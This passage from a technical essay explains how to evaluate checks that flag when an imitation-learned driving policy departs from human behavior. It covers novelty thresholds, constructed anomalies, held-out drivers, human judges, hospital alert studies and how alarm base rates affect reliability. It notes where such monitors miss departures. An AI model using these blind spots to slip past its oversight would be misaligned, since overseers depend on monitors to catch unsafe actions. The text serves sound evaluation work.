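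Menda and colleagues suggest a smoother rule, in which the allowed discrepancy shrinks as doubt grows. This works in their setting because the demonstrator's action is still a good guide in an unfamiliar state. Using the same rule with a human model would be a mistake, because the model's scores become less reliable as doubt grows, which is when the rule gives them more weight.

The threshold for novelty should then depend on how much data the human model has. With the add-one estimate used earlier, the model needs 52 recorded cases of a situation before it can flag an action that no demonstrator took. With 10,000 recordings, this puts the threshold at ln(10,000/52), or 5.3 nats. The flood's novelty is 6.9 nats, which is above the threshold, so the check doesn't use the human model there. With 100,000 recordings, about 100 of them floods, the threshold rises to 7.6 nats and the flood falls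 below it. If no demonstrator accelerated hard into the water in any of those floods, that action scores about 4.6 nats and the check blocks it, while stopping, driving on and reversing all pass.

Neither Römer and colleagues nor Menda and colleagues tested this design, and it relies heavily on the novelty score. If the novelty score is low for a flooded junction and the human model predicts the same actions as for a clear one, the check lets the car drive into the water.

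## Testing which departures each check misses

Each of these checks misses some kind of departure, and ordinary test driving may never bring that kind up. In 10,000 situations, a perfect copy of the demonstrators reverses at a clear junction about once. A builder who wants to know how a check responds to reversals has to produce some on purpose, and the same goes for floods. A full test needs four sets of examples:

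- Familiar situations with human-like actions: recordings of people at clear junctions and crossings that neither the imitator nor the check has learned from.
- Familiar situations with non-human actions: the same recordings, with some of the actions replaced.
- Unfamiliar situations with human-like actions: recordings of people in conditions that the training data lack.
- Unfamiliar situations with non-human actions: those recordings, again with replaced actions.

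An alarm is correct only when the action is non-human. If the builder uses novelty only to decide when to trust the human model, a flood should slow the car without blocking the action, so the test has to record which response occurred. The FIPER paper also sorted its rollouts into four groups, but by success and failure rather than by what a person would have done.

### Making non-human actions in familiar situations

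The easiest method is to swap actions between recordings. The builder takes a recording of a driver stopping for a pedestrian and replaces the stop with "drive on" from a recording of a clear junction. People drive on often, so a check that ignores the situation scores this action as very normal. The swap therefore tests whether the check compares the action with its situation.

Some published measures of human-likeness would fail this test. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained simulated robot hands to open doors and hammer nails. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one collection of points would have to move to match another. They compute it once for situations and once for actions. Swapping actions between situations changes neither collection, so neither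 distance changes. (They also use a measure that takes order into account, which would register some swaps.)

Swapping in an action drawn at random from all the demonstrators' driving usually produces nothing wrong. The action is "drive on" 86 percent of the time and "stop" 14 percent, both of which are normal at a clear junction, and only about 3 in 10,000 are reversals. Drawing from actions recorded at floods works better, since people reverse at one flood in five. The builder then has to discard the human-like swaps, using a person's judgment or a model trained on different recordings. The builder must not use the check's own human model for this, because if only swaps above 4 nats under that model stay in the test, a check with a threshold of 4 nats will detect all of them by construction.

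A steering angle swapped in from another recording also seldom fits the angle a moment earlier, so a check may detect the jump instead of the bad choice. The rest of the recording still shows the results of the original driver's action. If that driver stopped, the next image shows a stopped car, whatever action was swapped in. Swaps therefore can't test a check that waits for an action's consequences. They also can't test one that compares the imitator's plans, because the imitator never planned the swapped action.

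Actions from a stronger or differently trained agent fit together over time, but many of them are not departures. Even Stockfish often plays the move that Maia rates as most likely for a person. A perfect check would pass many of Stockfish's moves, so the builder needs to label each action rather than the whole agent. Such agents can also be strange in ways that an imitator is not. Guo and colleagues mention shaking and spinning, which an imitator of people has little reason to learn, so a check that catches a shaking agent may still miss a car that reverses smoothly.

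An early checkpoint is a copy of the imitator saved partway through training. It is the least artificial of the three sources because its mistakes come from the same network and data as the finished imitator's, but they are probably clumsier and more hesitant than the errors that survive training. To test for a confident error, the builder can plant one, for example by changing the label to "reverse" at one in every hundred clear junctions and training a second imitator on the altered data. This imitator does reverse, so the builder can use its plans and the images that follow for testing, but it still has only the faults that the builder thought of.

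### How OIL-AD makes its anomalies

*OIL-AD*, the detector for sequences of decisions, shows how much a result can depend on the way the anomalies are constructed. Its normal data are taxi trips in Chengdu, voyages of cargo ships and tankers off Australia, and landings by a trained program in a simulated lunar lander. The paper constructs two types of anomaly from these data.

For *policy anomalies*, the researchers replaced 60 percent of a normal taxi trip with a detour that added 20 steps on a 50-by-50 grid. They gave ships a detour of 2 extra degrees. For the lander, they used weaker agents that averaged 57 points, compared with 281 for the normal agent. For *perturbed anomalies*, the taxi took a random action with probability 0.4 at each step. For ships and landers, they added random noise to the recorded situations but did not change the actions.

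These types do not match the four cases. A detour changes the taxi's actions but also takes it into other streets, so a novelty check could detect it without considering the actions. Noise in a ship's recorded position makes the situation look odd, although the captain did nothing unusual. A detector could therefore score well on either type and still miss a bad action in a familiar place.

OIL-AD's F1 score was 98 or higher for both types of lander anomaly and 80.4 for both types of taxi anomaly, but only 39.6 and 45.5 for ships. Its researchers attribute the low ship scores to how much normal voyages differ in destination, speed and route. The anomalies are also large, and a detour that takes up most of a trip gives a detector far more evidence than a reversal that lasts one step.

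### Recording people in unfamiliar conditions

Waiting for floods takes too long, but almost any recorded condition can stand in for one. For example, the builder can remove every night drive from the data, train the imitator and the check on the rest, and test on the night drives. Every action in those drives is human, so nobody has to label it. Repeating the test with rain, snow and another city shows how much the result depends on the condition. However, the tested check is slightly poorer than the one that will go into the car, which learns from all the recordings.

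A check for departures from human behavior should not flag an imitator that drives into floods as often as people do. If the company still wants to stop the car from doing this, it needs to label danger separately in the recordings and add a second alarm to the car.

Non-human actions in unfamiliar situations, such as floods, are the hardest to collect because the builder has to know what people don't do in them. If 300 drivers meet a flood and none accelerates hard, the builder can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a hundred would. If one situation in 1,000 involves a flood, observing 300 drivers in floods takes about 300,000 ordinary recordings, or a flooded test track. Most builders will have to settle for actions so extreme that nobody disputes they are non-human. A check that catches those may still miss milder ones.

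### Holding out whole demonstrators

A builder also needs to know how often the check flags human behavior that is merely unusual. Suppose the company recorded 20 drivers equally often, and nearly all the stops at clear junctions come from one nervous driver who stops at every one. If the builder splits the recordings at random, this driver appears in both the training and the test data. The human model then gives stopping a probability of about one in twenty, which scores 3.0 nats, below the threshold of 4.

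If the builder instead holds out all of this driver's data, the human model learns from about 8,550 clear junctions where almost nobody stopped. If nobody did, stopping scores 9.1 nats under the add-one estimate, and the check raises an alarm at every clear junction the nervous driver reaches. This test better predicts how the check will treat a kind of human driving that the company did not record. Repeating it for each driver gives 20 false-alarm rates. Here 19 are close to zero and one is about 90 percent, although the average is below 5 percent.

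Computer games provide some evidence of such variety. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) describe earlier research in which less skilled players of a shooting game were statistical outliers among experts. They also trained their own classifier to tell people from programs in a tactical war game. It recognized 81 percent of the human examples, so as a departure alarm it would have wrongly flagged the other 19 percent. They divided the game logs into five parts and tested on each in turn, but do not report keeping each player's games together. If the same player's games were in both the training and test data, the false-alarm rate for new players could be higher.

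### Why task failure is a poor label

Robot studies usually label runs by task failure, which is easy to observe but only a rough proxy for departure from human behavior. Suppose an imitator completes 80 of 100 runs. Ten of its 20 failures are ones a person might have had, such as dropping a nut, and the other ten are departures. Ten of its successes are also departures because they include a movement that no person would make. A perfect departure check would flag exactly these 20 runs. Scored against task failure, it would detect 10 of 20 failures and raise 10 false alarms in 80 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 69 percent. A check that flagged every failed run and no others would score 100 percent but miss half of the departures.

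A non-human success occurred in the tactical war game when a program had two units left and its opponent had one. One of the program's units was aiming at the enemy, but its teammate stood in the line of fire. It fired anyway, killing both the teammate and the enemy, and the program won. Świechowski and Ślęzak report that people rarely do this because they usually avoid harming their own units. A label for task failure marks the move as correct because the program won.

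Guo and colleagues report that conventional reinforcement learning agents can complete tasks with simulated robot hands, but that people easily recognize them as non-human. People had more trouble recognizing agents that chose among short sequences of actions learned from human demonstrations.

### Asking people which behavior is human

Human judgments can provide a closer label. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded seven people and two reinforcement learning agents navigating to a target in a large 3D video game. The "symbolic" agent received only positions, distances and similar numbers, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image of how far away things were. Sixty judges, in two groups of 30, watched pairs of videos and chose the one more likely to show a person.

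Judges who compared people with the hybrid agent were right 84 percent of the time on average, and those who compared people with the symbolic agent were right 77 percent of the time. The majority was right for all 12 pairs of a person and an agent. A single judge's labels are therefore rather noisy, but a majority vote among 30 judges worked well here.

Devlin and colleagues then trained six classifiers to replace the judges. Because human judgments are expensive, the classifiers learned from *identity labels*, which record whether a human or an agent produced the behavior. Four players supplied the human training data, and the other three supplied the human test data. The classifiers' accuracy on the test data ranged from 58.3 to 85.0 percent. The two most accurate used only the character's position, and one of them had the usual design of a GAIL discriminator. This is mildly encouraging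 for using a discriminator as a check, but the agents had never been trained to imitate people, so they were probably easier to recognize than an imitator would be.

When judges saw the two agents side by side, they usually chose the hybrid one as more human-like, but the classifiers' rankings agreed poorly with these choices. Identity labels give no direct information about this finer difference, because both agents have the label "agent". A test of an imitator has the same problem if it counts every action of the imitator as non-human. It then penalizes a check for passing the many actions that any person would have taken.

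Players had to end each recording by hand, so the human videos also ended with a moment of standing still, a harmless difference that could identify them as human. Devlin and colleagues removed this difference by cutting the last one to three seconds of the human videos. A builder who compares human and imitator recordings should check for similar recording artifacts before trusting the result.

More recent studies have refined the method. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) asks people to find the AI player in chess segments of five moves per side. It leaves out openings because memorized moves reveal little about who is playing. A driving test should likewise favor situations where the action can distinguish a person from the imitator. The chess study also includes games between two people and lets judges answer "Neither." Researchers need such games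 to measure how often judges raise false alarms.

Language models may make some labels cheaper. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or exceeded human judges at telling people's messages from a model's in most conditions. That result is for text, and there is no similar evidence here for videos of driving.

### Having experts review alerts

Game judges rate whole clips, while a run-time check has to rate single actions. Research on hospital alerts comes closer to this. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of 2,878 heart-surgery patients to model when doctors order each drug or laboratory test. For a new decision y about a patient in condition x,

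anomaly score = 1 − P(y | x)

This ranks decisions in the same order as surprise does. A decision triggered an alert only if the model still scored it as unusual given the patient's condition the next day, so the alert score was the lower of the two days' scores.

Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, reviewed 222 alerts from later patients. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought it was.

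| Alerts | Reviewed | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 222 | 55% |
| Missing laboratory tests | 101 | 66% |
| Drugs continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% |
| Missing drugs | 55 | 40% |

The share of useful alerts rose from 25 percent for the decisions scored as least unusual to 66 percent for those scored as most unusual. This is good evidence that how improbable a decision is in its context helps predict whether it deserves attention, though about a third of the alerts for the most unusual decisions were not useful.

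One of the false alerts recommended continuing heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding. Only the written notes mentioned the bleeding, and the model did not use them, so the decision looked unusual. A driving check that cannot detect a police officer's hand signal would make the same kind of mistake. Other false alerts occurred when doctors used a less common alternative, which is unusual but still human behavior.

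These labels still differ from the ones a builder needs, because the physicians judged whether an alert was useful, not whether other doctors would have made the same decision. They also disagreed often. Two physicians in the same group agreed about usefulness in 59 to 80 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60.

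More seriously, the physicians reviewed only decisions that had triggered alerts, so the study can't provide a detection rate. Valko and colleagues could estimate one in their pneumonia study because their physicians reviewed mostly cases that a detector had not picked out. A builder should therefore give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged actions without saying which is which, and ask separately whether a person would take each action in that situation and whether it would matter.

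### How many alarms are real

Test sets usually contain far more departures than normal operation does, and this makes alarms look more reliable than they will be. Suppose an imitator departs from human behavior once in 10,000 steps. The check detects 99 percent of departures and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In a million steps:

- 100 steps are departures, and the check flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 steps are normal, and the check flags 9,999 of them.
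- 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is just under 1 percent.

Accuracy does not show this. The check is right on 99 percent of steps, but a check that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99 percent.

In OIL-AD's taxi test, one trip in seven had a detour. The detector found 84 percent of the detours, and 77 percent of its alarms were real, which implies that it raised false alarms on about 4 percent of normal trips. If only one trip in 10,000 had a detour, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 500 would be real.

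Knowing the exact human frequencies does not remove the problem. In the driving example, the action check with a threshold of 4 nats raises about 109 alarms per 100,000 situations for a perfect copy of the demonstrators. If an imitator adds 10 non-human actions per 100,000 situations and the check catches all of them, 10 of about 119 alarms are real, or 8 percent.

The false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real in the million-step case. The builder needs about 30,000 independent normal steps with no false alarms to show this with 95 percent confidence. Successive moments of one drive are not independent, so the test needs many more than 30,000 steps of driving.

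Hospitals show what can happen when alarms are frequent. In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues (2013) had 16 physicians assess alerts about missing orders in intensive care, and 52 percent were correct. They estimate that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or a false one for each patient every two to four days. That rate may be tolerable, but in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, physicians dismissed 91.2 percent of one kind of alert and took less than two seconds to dismiss 56.9 percent of all the alerts they received. A dismissal does not prove that the alert was wrong, and people who dismiss alarms by habit will dismiss some of the real ones.

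A few causes may account for many of the nuisance alarms. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at one hospital system produced nearly half of all overrides. A builder who records the cause of each alarm can find such causes and fix them without raising the threshold for everything else.

### Reporting each case separately

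A check can fail on every example of one of the four cases and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples, and the builder compares a novelty check with a human model that has no recordings of floods. The non-human actions are reversing at a clear junction and accelerating hard into a flood. The last two columns give the share of correct responses, to the nearest percent.

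| Test set | Examples | Novelty check | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, human-like | 700 | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar, non-human | 50 | **0%** | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, human-like | 50 | **0%** | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, non-human | 200 | 100% | **0%** |
| **All together** | 1,000 | **90%** | **80%** |

The novelty check looks better, with 90 percent accuracy, but it misses every reversal and flags every sensible driver at a flood. If the test instead had 200 reversals at clear junctions and 50 cases of accelerating into a flood, the novelty check would get 75 percent and the human model 95. The ranking depends on how many examples of each kind the builder collected. Balanced accuracy does not solve this, because it combines both kinds of non-human action into one detection rate.

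The tactical war game had a similar problem. Both players were programs in more than 96 percent of the matches, so a classifier that always answered "program" would have had high accuracy. Świechowski and Ślęzak therefore used an F1 score averaged over the two classes, and got 0.92. But their results for human players work out to an F1 score of about 0.84, so the score for programs must have been close to 1.

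A useful report gives the number of examples in each of the four sets and the share that the check flagged. It breaks down the results for non-human actions by how the builder made them, since a check may catch swaps but miss a planted fault. For human behavior, it gives the false-alarm rate for each held-out driver and each held-out condition. It also states how often the builder expects departures in normal operation and what share of alarms would be real at that rate.

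The number of examples matters most for rare cases. If a check catches all 50 non-human actions in a test set, its true detection rate could still be as low as 94 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it catches all ten examples from ten floods, the true rate could be as low as 74 percent.
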